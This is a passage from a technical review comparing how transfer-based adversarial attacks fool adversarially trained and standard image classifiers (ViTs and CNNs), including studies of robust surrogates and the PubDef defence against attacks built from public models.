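| Translation | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| LGV | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Square (queries) | 16.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | 43.8% | 26.0% | 27.1% | 26.0% |

All four targets had adversarial training. Against a ResNet-50 without it, LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images.

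The first column is perhaps the most useful for a defender. This ResNet-50 has only 35.0% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, yet it stops nearly all the transferred images. Switching to Swin-L raises white-box robustness by almost 25 points but lowers transfer success by only one or two. A defender concerned only with attacks like these could use a smaller robust model that needs less compute.

The drop from 90.1% to about 1% also overstates how much adversarial training protects a transformer, because an undefended ResNet-50 is an easy target for attacks built on another ResNet. In the July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities, every attack built on ResNet-50 except OPS fooled an undefended ViT-B on at most 3.0% of images at the same budget. The measures and attacks differ, but most of the transformer's resistance preceded adversarial training.

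Djilani and colleagues did not include OPS, and their ordinary surrogates were all CNNs, so they did not test an attack built on a standard ViT against one of the leading robust transformers. This test matters because undefended ViTs share weaknesses with each other much more than with CNNs, and it is unclear how much of this overlap remains after adversarial training. An attacker can also use an adversarially trained surrogate, which is why *Defense That Attacks* (2025) presents published robust models as a risk.

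### The adversarially trained target in the 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark ran OPS against an adversarially trained model at 16/255. The model's error is 39.7% under a plain iterated attack, 60.9% under OPS and 70.8% under DRA, which first fine-tunes its surrogate. No other untargeted attack in the benchmark raises the error above 50.5%.

Wang and colleagues label this target "AT" and cite a fast form of adversarial training from 2020, but do not give its architecture or clean accuracy. The original ImageNet experiments with that method used a ResNet-50 and small budgets such as 2/255. The target is therefore probably a CNN, and its scores are only indirect evidence about robust ViTs.

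The similar scores of the weakest attacks suggested that much of the 39.7% is clean error, and results from a stronger attack called variance tuning support this. Switching from the plain iterated attack to variance tuning raises VGG-16's error from 36.5% to 70.8%, but the adversarially trained model's error only to 41.9%. Its lowest error under any attack is 38.4%, and its clean error is unlikely to be much higher, since that attack would then have to correct many misclassified images by accident.

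The table shows what the benchmark's figures would mean under two assumptions about the clean error, ignoring any images that an attack happens to correct. The two middle columns give the share of initially correctly classified images that each attack causes the model to misclassify.

| Attack | Error, all images | If clean error is 30% | If clean error is 38.4% | Error of the undefended ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
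| Plain iterated attack | 39.7% | 13.9% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 25.1% | 14.9% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 90.6% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 75.3% |

The figures in the 38.4% column are probably more accurate. The uncertainty matters a lot for the plain attack but very little for DRA, which makes the model misclassify more than half of the images it had classified correctly with either set of figures.

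Choosing a model by raw error rates could mislead a defender. Under the plain attack, the adversarially trained model's error rate is about five times that of the undefended ViT, mostly because the model is less accurate even without an attack, not because it is more vulnerable. Under MEF or OPS, the adversarially trained model is clearly better. Under DRA, the two have similar error rates, so this kind of adversarial training helps little against that attack.

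Ordinary errors rarely count as successes in targeted attacks, because a model that is merely inaccurate rarely outputs the particular label the attacker wants. Against the adversarially trained model, nearly all the targeted attacks in the benchmark produced the chosen label on at most 0.3% of images. OPS produced it on 45.2%, compared with 13.0% for the undefended ViT. Across all five defended systems, OPS succeeded on 36.3% to 70.0% of images, compared with 13.0% to 34.3% across the seven undefended models other than the surrogate.

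Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks have limited effect on defences, which fits the results for the adversarially trained model under every attack except OPS. After 300 steps of averaging, the OPS perturbation may consist mostly of broad patterns typical of the target class, which a robust model has learned to rely on. If this explains the result, a robust ViT could have the same weakness, which would be simple to test. Architecture may also have contributed, if the surrogate and target were both ResNet-50s.

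### Larger budgets and other norms

A budget of 16/255 is probably at least four times what the benchmark's target trained on, so some failure is to be expected, though it can be small. In another test by Djilani and colleagues, apparently also at 16/255, LGV changed the answers of an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images and those of a robust one on 15.2%. Giving the attack five times as many steps raised the robust model's figure only to 16.4%. How well a robust model resists attacks at this budget seems to depend mainly on whether they are as strong as OPS or DRA.

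Attackers can also spread their changes across an image differently. Singh and colleagues trained only with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, then tested with limits of 2 on the perturbation's overall length (ℓ2) and 75 on the sum of its absolute changes (ℓ1). Colour values ranged from 0 to 1. The ViTs in the table were trained with the full recipe.

| Model | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
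| ViT-S | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The ℓ1 limit allows only 3% of the total change an ℓ∞ attacker can make at 4/255, but the ℓ1 attacker can concentrate that change, for example by switching 75 values from zero to full brightness. The model never saw changes like that in training. For ViT-S, the convolutional stem adds 12.9 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1, far more than under the norm used in training. These are white-box results. A transferred attack with the same limits would do less damage, but how much less is unknown for these models.

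### The loss of clean accuracy

Better training recipes have also made robust ViTs more accurate on ordinary images. Singh and colleagues raised a small ViT's clean accuracy from 61.5% with basic training to 72.5% with a convolutional stem and the full recipe, so poor training caused part of the accuracy loss that people used to attribute to robustness.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images. XCiT-S reaches 82.0% after standard training, while the best adversarially trained XCiT, apparently a larger model, reaches 73.8%. The difference is about 82 more mistakes per 1,000 images.

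Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the clean accuracies of the undefended and the robust model, $q$ the share of incoming images that are adversarial, and $s$ the attack's success rate on images the undefended model would otherwise get right. The undefended model's overall accuracy is then $c_0(1 - qs)$. Even if attacks never fool the robust model, it is more accurate overall only when

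$$qs > 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_0}$$

For the two XCiT models, the right-hand side is about 0.10. If fewer than one image in ten is adversarial, the robust model makes more mistakes in total, no matter how strong the attack is. At 4/255, where OPS has a success rate of 8.2%, the robust model makes more mistakes even if every image is adversarial. At 16/255, where success rates range from 65.0% to 90.6%, it starts to make fewer mistakes when between 11% and 15% of images are adversarial. This threshold is higher if some attacks also fool the robust model.

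This counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes often matter more than others. The operator of an upload filter may accept 82 random errors to stop one person from getting the same banned picture through at will, but that trade makes little sense for a photo-sorting app.

One way to recover the lost accuracy is to blend a robust model's output with that of a standard one. The second-ranked system on the list in *RobustBlack* combines a ConvNeXt and a Swin-L this way and keeps 58.5% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. Yet several transfer attacks, including those using momentum and random resizing, fooled it more often than they fooled models with basic adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect the standard model is the cause, since it resembles the surrogates that attackers normally use.

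## Attacks made on adversarially trained models

Anyone can download adversarially trained models from public leaderboards such as RobustBench, so an attacker can use one as the surrogate. Attacks built on these robust models fool other robust models far more often than attacks built on standard models do. They also fool most standard ViTs at a budget of 16/255 but seldom work at 4/255, and researchers disagree about how much of a threat they are.

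### The 36-model study

In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained 36 architectures, 29 CNNs and seven ViTs, and used public weights for the standard versions. Testing every pair would have required 5,184 combinations, so they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets. Each had a standard and a robust version, which gave eight surrogate models and sixteen target models.

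Their attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), is the momentum attack with a different gradient. At each step it takes 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the image's own pixel values:

$$IG_i(x) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial f\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,x\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate's output for the true label. Like the random transformations in OPS, the brightness changes probably average out some of the surrogate's peculiarities. The test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255.

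| Surrogate → target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 80% |
| Robust → standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 66% |
| Standard → robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 25% |
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 58% |

Awad and colleagues report the accuracies under attack. The clean accuracies are averages of the figures in their appendix. The last column is the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, which ignores any images that the model misclassified when clean but classified correctly under attack.

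The reported accuracies include images that the target misclassified before the attack, which exaggerates the contrast between 13.16% and 26.58%. Attacks made with robust surrogates reduce the accuracy of both robust and non-robust targets by about 51 percentage points, so robust targets have lower accuracy after the attack mainly because they were less accurate before it.

The main finding still holds after this correction. Against robust targets, replacing a standard surrogate with a robust one raises the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified from 25% to 80%. Against standard targets, the increase is much smaller, from 58% to 66%.

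### How much the study says about ViTs

The collection has seven ViTs, but the transfer test used only ViT-Tiny/16 as a surrogate and ViT-B/16 as a target. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/16 under each attack.

| Surrogate architecture | Standard target, standard surrogate | Standard target, robust surrogate | Robust target, standard surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
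| No attack | 83.80% | 83.80% | 68.15% | 68.15% |
| DenseNet121 | 53.05% | 34.60% | 54.50% | 21.50% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 43.85% | 29.65% | 53.10% | 16.80% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.35% | 39.95% | 57.00% | 19.60% |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 33.90% | 39.45% | 48.30% | 6.90% |

Robust CNNs were better surrogates than standard CNNs against both versions of ViT-B/16. Among ViT surrogates, however, a standard ViT attacked another standard ViT more successfully than the robust ViT-Tiny did. An attacker who already has a surrogate from the target's family may therefore gain nothing from using a robust one. The paper reports 11.95% for the robust ViT pair in its text but 6.90% in its full table.

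Among robust models, attacks transferred better from CNNs to ViTs than from ViTs to CNNs, which reverses the usual pattern. Attacks made on robust CNNs caused the robust ViT-B/16 to misclassify 72% of the images it had classified correctly, while attacks made on the robust ViT-Tiny caused robust CNNs to misclassify 63%. Between standard models, the rates were 37% from CNN to ViT and 47% from ViT to CNN. The reversal would fit the frequency explanation of transfer if adversarial training makes CNNs rely less on fine texture, because attacks made on them would then contain more of the broad patterns that affect ViTs. But the only robust ViT used to make attacks was ViT-Tiny, which has 5.7 million parameters, so these results can't establish a general rule.

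The robust models in this study were also only mildly robust. Awad and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch four times and uses every backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. This avoids the extra passes that ordinary adversarial training needs to build its attacks. They trained with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, compared with 16/255 in the transfer test. In white-box tests, the robust ViT-B/16 had 13.7% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 4/255, so it would probably have had little accuracy at 16/255 whichever robust surrogate the attacker used.

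### Robust classifiers at a smaller budget

In their July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test with four robust models from RobustBench: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a Swin-B. As in their other tests, they kept only images that every model classified correctly. At 4/255, PGD attacks transferred from one robust model to another on an average of 5.8% of images.

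The table shows how often each attack fooled the robust ViT-B.

| Robust surrogate | PGD, 4/255 | OPS, 4/255 | PGD, 16/255 | OPS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.4% | 9.6% | 36.8% | 65.0% |
| Swin-B | 13.6% | 13.8% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B itself (white-box) | 42.0% | 17.4% | 95.2% | 82.0% |

At 4/255, PGD attacks transferred to ViT-B from other robust models are 18% to 32% as successful as a white-box attack. The best surrogate, Swin-B, is also a transformer, and Mo and colleagues trained both models. Either the similar design or the shared training recipe could explain its lead. PGD attacks transferred from ViT-B to Swin-B succeeded on only 5.4% of images.

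Wang and colleagues note that PGD did about as well as OPS at 4/255, although PGD was not designed for transfer. They conclude that attacks transfer because robust models are alike, and that attack design contributes little. However, OPS was much weaker than PGD on the surrogates themselves at this budget. On ViT-B, for example, OPS succeeded on 17.4% of images and PGD on 42.0%, so a larger share of OPS's success transferred. At 16/255, OPS averaged 48.5% across robust pairs and PGD 37.2%, so attack design clearly matters at that budget.

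Sharing an architecture did not help attacks transfer much when only one of the two models was robust. At 4/255, PGD built on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and PGD built on the robust model fooled the standard one on 5.6%. For comparison, PGD from the standard ResNet-50 fooled standard models of other architectures on 2.8%. Attacks transfer among robust models about twice as often as that 2.8%, even though robust targets are harder to fool.

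Results on standard targets were very different at the larger budget of 16/255, where plain PGD built on the robust Swin-B fooled the four standard models on an average of 78.5% of images. The average includes 95.6% on the standard Swin-B, which shares the surrogate's architecture, but the attack also fooled the standard ViT-B on 71.4% of images. PGD built on a standard ResNet-50 fooled that ViT-B on only 3.0%.

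### Adversarial sensitivity maps

A high success rate shows that an attack transfers, but says little about why. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the models without attacking them, using what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. For each colour value in an image, they compute the gradient $G_i$ of the model's loss and keep only a label:

$$L_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |G_i| \leq 10^{-5} \\ +1 & \text{if } G_i > 10^{-5} \\ -1 & \text{if } G_i < -10^{-5} \end{cases}$$

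A label of +1 means brightening the value would raise the loss, −1 means darkening it would, and 0 means the model is nearly insensitive to it. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their maps, averaged over 100 images.

Suppose, for an image with four values, one model's map is (+1, 0, −1, 0) and another's is (+1, +1, −1, 0). The labels agree at the two positions where both models are sensitive, so the similarity is $2/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.82. If the second model's third label were +1, the disagreement at that position would cancel the agreement at the first, and the similarity would be zero.

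Wang and colleagues prefer these labels to raw gradients because robust models have gradients close to zero over much of the image. The robust models' maps concentrate on the object, while those of standard models look like scattered noise. The similarity was positive for every pair of robust models and close to zero for pairs that included a standard model. Attacks at 4/255 transferred best within the pairs with positive similarity, after adjusting for how easily white-box attacks fool each target.

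The maps use the same threshold for every model, so a very confident classifier can appear insensitive merely because its loss gradients are tiny. They also discard the size of the target's gradient, which affects how much damage a transferred step does.

The maps do not predict how well the attack from the robust Swin-B works on standard models. The similarity between robust and standard models is near zero, yet the attack succeeds on most images at 16/255. Wang and colleagues suggest that perturbations concentrated on the object still affect standard models, whereas scattered ones fall on places that a robust model ignores. This explains why attacks transfer better from robust models to standard ones than in the other direction. But a similarity near zero also means that the signs in the two models' maps agree no more often than they disagree, so the attack's success must depend on what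 happens between the original image, where they compute the maps, and the edge of the perturbation budget.

### Robustness, features and smoothness

The advantage of robust surrogates was known before 2025. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training to make targeted attacks at 16/255. Attacks made with the standard ResNet-50 caused a ViT to output the chosen label on 3.9% of images, compared with 33.4% and 36.0% for two mildly robust versions.

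As with the targeted OPS results, general damage to the image is unlikely to explain these successes, though it could contribute to attacks that accept any wrong label, such as the one from the robust Swin-B. A robust model's prediction changes mainly when features such as the shape of an animal's head change, so an attack on it may also alter what a person would recognise. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Awad and colleagues report whether people could still label the images correctly.

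A more robust surrogate did not always produce more successful attacks. Against VGG-16, the success rate rose from 40.0% with the standard surrogate to 78.8% with the less robust of the two versions, then fell to 62.4% with the more robust one. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use the fragile features that standard models rely on, so an attack made on it does not change those features. Against robust CNN targets, the success rate kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

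Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. They used integrated gradients to find which pixels drove DenseNet121's predictions. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Other models also rely on the head and legs, so changing those features should fool more of them. A few such pictures make this explanation plausible, but they don't show that the choice of features causes the difference in transfer.

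Robust models still differ in some respects. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared models trained to the same level of robustness. On ImageNet, their internal representations became more similar as robustness increased, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, most similarity measures showed no clear trend. Even on ImageNet, the models' predictions for ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased. Shared features can still help an attack when predictions differ, because an untargeted attack only has to make both models wrong, and they don't have to give the same wrong label.

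*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2023) attributes the rise and fall in attack success to two competing effects. Adversarial training smooths the surrogate's loss, which helps transfer, but it also tends to make the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of standard targets. As the training budget grows, smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling, so the best surrogate for attacking standard models is only slightly robust.

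As the attacker's budget grows, the surrogate's smoothness matters more and the similarity of its gradients to the target's matters less. Zhang and colleagues compared many CIFAR-10 surrogates by how often their attacks fooled DenseNet-121. When the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation of success with smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70, while its correlation with gradient similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.59. The success of a small perturbation depends mostly on its initial direction. With a larger budget, the attack moves further, and a smooth surrogate's gradients keep much the same direction along the way, so the attack can build up one consistent pattern. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the shift was weaker and varied by target.

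Success rates on ImageNette nonetheless depended strongly on the budget. Against VGG-16, attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 succeeded on 11.2% of images at 4/255, and those made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded on 14.7%. At 16/255, the rates were 61.7% and 96.5%. All the targets were CNNs, but the same mechanism could explain why attacks made on the robust Swin-B transfer so well to standard ViTs at the larger budget, even though the sensitivity maps show no similarity at the original image.

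### How far the results agree

The largest comparison of surrogates found that robust models are not always better surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models. Their ImageNet tests used a budget of 4/255, with 68 standard targets and 17 from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the targets' error. The ranges cover three robust surrogates.

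| Target | Standard surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.2 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| Robust | 1.7 | 3.4 to 4.4 |

At this budget, attacks transfer best when a robust surrogate is used against a robust target and a standard surrogate against a standard one. A mismatch weakens the attack far more when the target is standard. The robust surrogates in this test came from a leaderboard that ranks models by robustness at the full 4/255, so they may have been past the point where Zhang and colleagues found that more robustness reduces transfer. This could explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a small benefit at 4/255 and Fenaux and colleagues saw a large loss.

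Fenaux and colleagues also report that a surrogate's robustness does not predict how well its attacks transfer to other robust models. Across their ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and Springer and colleagues found that transfer increased steadily with robustness within one architecture.

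In all these studies, attacks transfer better to robust targets from robust surrogates than from standard ones. The perturbation budget explains part of the gap between the December and July results for robust pairs. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255, PGD transfer among their robust models rose from 5.8% to 37.2%.

That is still less than half the loss in *Defense That Attacks*, where robust targets lost about 80% of the images they had classified correctly. Weaker training of that study's models probably explains some of the remaining gap. White-box PGD at 4/255 makes its robust ViT-B/16 misclassify about 80% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 42.0% for the robust ViT-B in the July study. The attacks, step counts and images also differ, so we can't tell from these results how much each factor contributes.

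The two studies also differ on which targets are more vulnerable to attacks made with a robust surrogate. Awad and colleagues found that robust targets lost a larger share of correctly classified images than standard ones, 80% against 66%. In the July study, PGD from the robust Swin-B at 16/255 fooled the standard ViT-B on 71.4% of images and the robust ViT-B on 54.6%. Robust models appear to share weaknesses, but a well-trained one can resist many attacks that exploit them. Running the December attack on the July models at both budgets would be an easy way to check this.

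### What a publisher of robust weights should infer

Publishing a robust model gives attackers another surrogate, which increases the risk only if it works better than the ones they already have. RobustBench already offers many robust models, so one more with a common design and training recipe probably adds little risk to other people's systems. The publisher's own private models are more exposed, because the published model may resemble them more closely than any other model an attacker can find.

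Deploying a model with published weights gives attackers white-box access. Against the robust ViT-B in the July study, white-box attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time at 4/255, compared with 13.6% for attacks transferred from the best robust surrogate. If a company instead published one model and deployed another trained the same way from a different random initialization, the success rate would presumably fall between these figures, but neither the December nor the July study tested such a pair of ViTs.

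Keeping secret whether a deployed model is robust offers little protection. Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which the attacker chooses a standard or robust surrogate and the defender chooses a standard or robust target. With VNI-FGSM, a variance-tuning attack, the error on ImageNet is 36.41% when both choose robust models. If the defender can keep the choice secret, using a standard model 21.5% of the time lowers the expected error to 36.07%, because the attacker then sometimes has the wrong surrogate. The largest reduction from secrecy on ImageNet for any of the nine attacks was 0.64 percentage points.

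Developers should test robust ViTs with robust surrogates before release, because standard surrogates can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Defense That Attacks*, the robust ViT-B/16 kept at least 53.1% accuracy against attacks built on standard CNNs, but 21.5% or less against attacks built on robust CNNs. Wang and colleagues similarly warn in their February 2026 survey that an attack's success on standard models does not always predict its success on defended ones. Awad and colleagues also recommend that developers measure how well attacks built on their own model transfer to others.

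An operator who switches at random between several robust models should check how often one image fools more than one of them. In the July study, Wang and colleagues recommend training defences to have different weaknesses, for example by making their sensitivity maps less similar. They do not test such training, and it could fail in the same way as ensembles trained only to have perpendicular gradients, which remained easy to fool.

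## PubDef: training against attacks from public models

Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who has its weights, and it makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. PubDef, which Sitawarin and colleagues introduced in 2023, prepares a model only for attacks built on public models. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way was 63.0% accurate under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. All the defended models were CNNs, and there seems to be no published test of PubDef on a ViT or against the strongest attacks developed after 2023.

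### What the attacker can do

Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who can download every public model for the task and run any known attack on it. The attacker doesn't have the target's weights or training data, can't train or fine-tune a network, and can submit a few finished images but not a long series of queries. Sitawarin and colleagues chose these limits because training a surrogate takes data and expertise, and other defences can catch query attacks. The attacker knows how the defence works and picks whichever combination of public model and algorithm does the most damage.

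The rule against fine-tuning excludes some low-effort attacks, such as LGV and DRA, which train a public surrogate further before attacking it. Anyone can download the ImageNet training images, so on that task the rule assumes that attackers won't make the effort to fine-tune, even though they could.

### From a matrix game to a single model

With $s$ public source models and $a$ algorithms, the attacker has $sa$ possible attacks. In the simpler of two games, the defender trains a separate model against each attack by minimising

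$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + L(f_\theta(x_{adv}), y)\right]$$

where $x_{adv}$ is the adversarial version of the training image $x$. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, it comes from a fixed source model, so the defender can make it before training starts.

The defender then picks one of these models at random for each image, with probabilities calculated in much the same way as for Rathbun and colleagues' mixtures of defences. With four source models and PGD as the only algorithm, the average accuracy when both sides choose as well as they can (the value of the game) was 73.0%.

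Choosing at random wastes much of what the models have learned. Suppose two models each keep 95% accuracy against the attack they trained on and 45% against the other one. A random choice between them gives 70% under either attack. In the more complex game, the defender trains one model on all the attacks together:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{i=1}^{sa} \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x_{adv,i}), y)\right]$$

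The weights $\pi_i$ add up to one and represent how often the attacker uses each attack. With equal weights, the single model had 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accuracy under the four attacks.

However, the defender can no longer calculate the best strategy. In the simpler game, expected accuracy is linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find the best strategy. A trained network's accuracy isn't linear in $\pi$, and no efficient method is known. PubDef therefore sets the attack weights by rules of thumb. The simplest rule draws one attack at random for each batch, while DynamicLoss gives more weight to attacks that currently cause a higher loss. The choice of rule made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet robust accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 63.0%, and DynamicLoss performed best.

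### The training images and what they cost

Sitawarin and colleagues found that a source model's training mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups: standard training, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, and training to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur. PubDef uses one source from each group, normally the most robust one. If another public model in the group produces much more damaging attacks, PubDef uses that model instead. For ImageNet, it used only three sources because RobustBench hosts no ℓ2-trained ImageNet models.

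For each source, the defender runs ten steps of PGD on every training image from four random starting points. On ImageNet this gives about 15 million adversarial images. If $T$ is the time for one epoch of ordinary adversarial training and $N$ is the number of epochs, training with four sources takes about

$$16T + 0.2NT$$

compared with $NT$ for adversarial training. The $16T$ pays for four versions from each of four sources. With 50 epochs, the totals are $26T$ and $50T$. An early version of the paper, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), said that adversarial training takes five to ten times longer, but the later version puts it at about twice as long.

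A defender can reuse the images to train several models, or cut the total to $14T$ by making only one version per source, which lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. But $T$ assumes ten attack steps per batch. The two-step adversarial training that Singh and colleagues used would also take about $14T$ for 50 epochs, so PubDef's main advantage is accuracy rather than speed.

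### Results and a doubtful comparison

The tests combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms. The table shows each defence's robust accuracy against the combination that damaged it most. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget, but it was probably the one RobustBench uses, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
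|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | – | – |
| TRS and adversarial | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Like TRS, DVERGE trains an ensemble whose members should not share adversarial examples. It trains each member on attacks made against the others and encourages them to use different internal features, rather than constraining their gradients as TRS does. Without adversarial training, DVERGE and TRS had only 33.4% and 30.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

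These ensembles make their members differ from each other, but not necessarily from the attacker's models. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore also tried a version of TRS that trains one model to have gradients that differ from those of a set of fixed public models. It reached 49.9%, far below the 88.6% of PubDef, which trains on the attacks themselves.

The ImageNet comparison with adversarial training is probably biased in PubDef's favor. The baseline, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, is also one of the public models used to generate the attacks. If the tests included attacks built on the baseline itself, its 36.2% is a white-box result. That figure is close to the 35.0% that Djilani and colleagues list against AutoAttack for what is probably the same model. The CIFAR-100 baseline is also among the attack sources, but the CIFAR-10 baseline isn't.

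The undefended ImageNet model's 0.0% accuracy also looks like a white-box result. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues at 4/255, the most damaging transfer attack still left standard ImageNet models with 28.9% accuracy on average.

A white-box result is a fair comparison if the alternative to PubDef is a public model, because the attacker would have that model's weights. It has little relevance to a company that adversarially trains its own model and keeps it private. In the tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the most damaging combination of attack and surrogate raised the error of robust ImageNet models by an average of 8.2 points. If a private version of the baseline lost about as much accuracy, it would keep roughly 55%, and PubDef's lead under attack would be about 8 points instead of 27, though it would still lead by 15.6 points on unaltered images.

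That lead matters a lot when attacks are rare. If an attack leaves an undefended model with 28.9% accuracy, PubDef makes fewer mistakes overall than the undefended model once about 5% of incoming images are adversarial. The adversarially trained baseline does so only once about 34% are adversarial, even if no attack ever fools it.

### Attacks missing from the training

PubDef trains only on PGD images from three or four source models, so nearly all of the 264 attacks were not used in training. Accuracy under the worst new attack was only 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 1.8 points lower on CIFAR-100, than under the worst training attack. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.6% when the attacker ran PGD on a new source model, and to 63.0% when the attacker ran a new algorithm on a source model from the training set. Part of each drop would occur even if the new attacks were no stronger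 on average, because the worst of many attacks tends to be worse than the worst of a few.

Also, the training sources for ImageNet were chosen with some knowledge of the sources counted as new. Sitawarin and colleagues checked attacks from all the public models when choosing the training sources, and swapped one of them as a result. A model published later would be a cleaner test because it could not have influenced that choice.

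The ImageNet result suggests that new algorithms are a bigger danger than new models, but all eleven algorithms date from 2022 or earlier. The strongest attack against PubDef combined momentum with random changes to the image and used an ordinary ResNet-50. OPS and MEF, which transfer much better to undefended models, came later.

Leaving out a group of sources can do far more damage than a new algorithm. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

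| Training sources | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| No standard model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| No ℓ∞-trained model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| No ℓ2-trained model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| No corruption-trained model | 94.9% | 56.9% |
| One random model from each group | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Four random models | 95.2% | 62.9% |

Whenever a group was missing, the most damaging attack came from that group. This is a concern for ImageNet, where neither the training nor the tests included an ℓ2-trained source. The 63.0% result therefore doesn't show how PubDef would do against an attacker who finds or trains such a model. Using all 24 sources on CIFAR-10, however, raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

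The ℓ∞-trained sources produced the strongest attacks, by a clear margin on CIFAR-100 and a slight one on the other datasets, which agrees with the results in *Defense That Attacks*. Including these sources makes PubDef's tests harder than most. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that tests using only standard surrogates understate the damage to robust models by a factor of 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet.

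Combining source models did not help the attacker on CIFAR-10. In *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin (2024) built three surrogate ensembles, each with one model from every group, and ran all 11 algorithms on each. PubDef had 91.7% accuracy even when the attacker could keep the best of the 33 results for each image, compared with 88.6% against the best attack from a single source model.

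In the main results, an attacker can't try several single-source attacks on the same image, even though the threat model allows more than one submission. Accuracy would be lower if an image counted as broken whenever any of the 264 attacks worked on it.

### Why a few sources might be enough

Sitawarin and colleagues think PubDef works against new attacks because transferred perturbations lie close to a low-dimensional structure. If so, training on attacks from a few sources may be enough to cover that structure, and the model loses less accuracy than it would by learning to resist every perturbation within the budget.

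To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between perturbations from different attacks on the same CIFAR-10 image. Random perturbations would have an average similarity of about zero. The average was 0.23 among attacks on ℓ∞-trained models, 0.24 among attacks on ℓ2-trained models and 0.17 between the two groups. It was only 0.04 among attacks on standard models.

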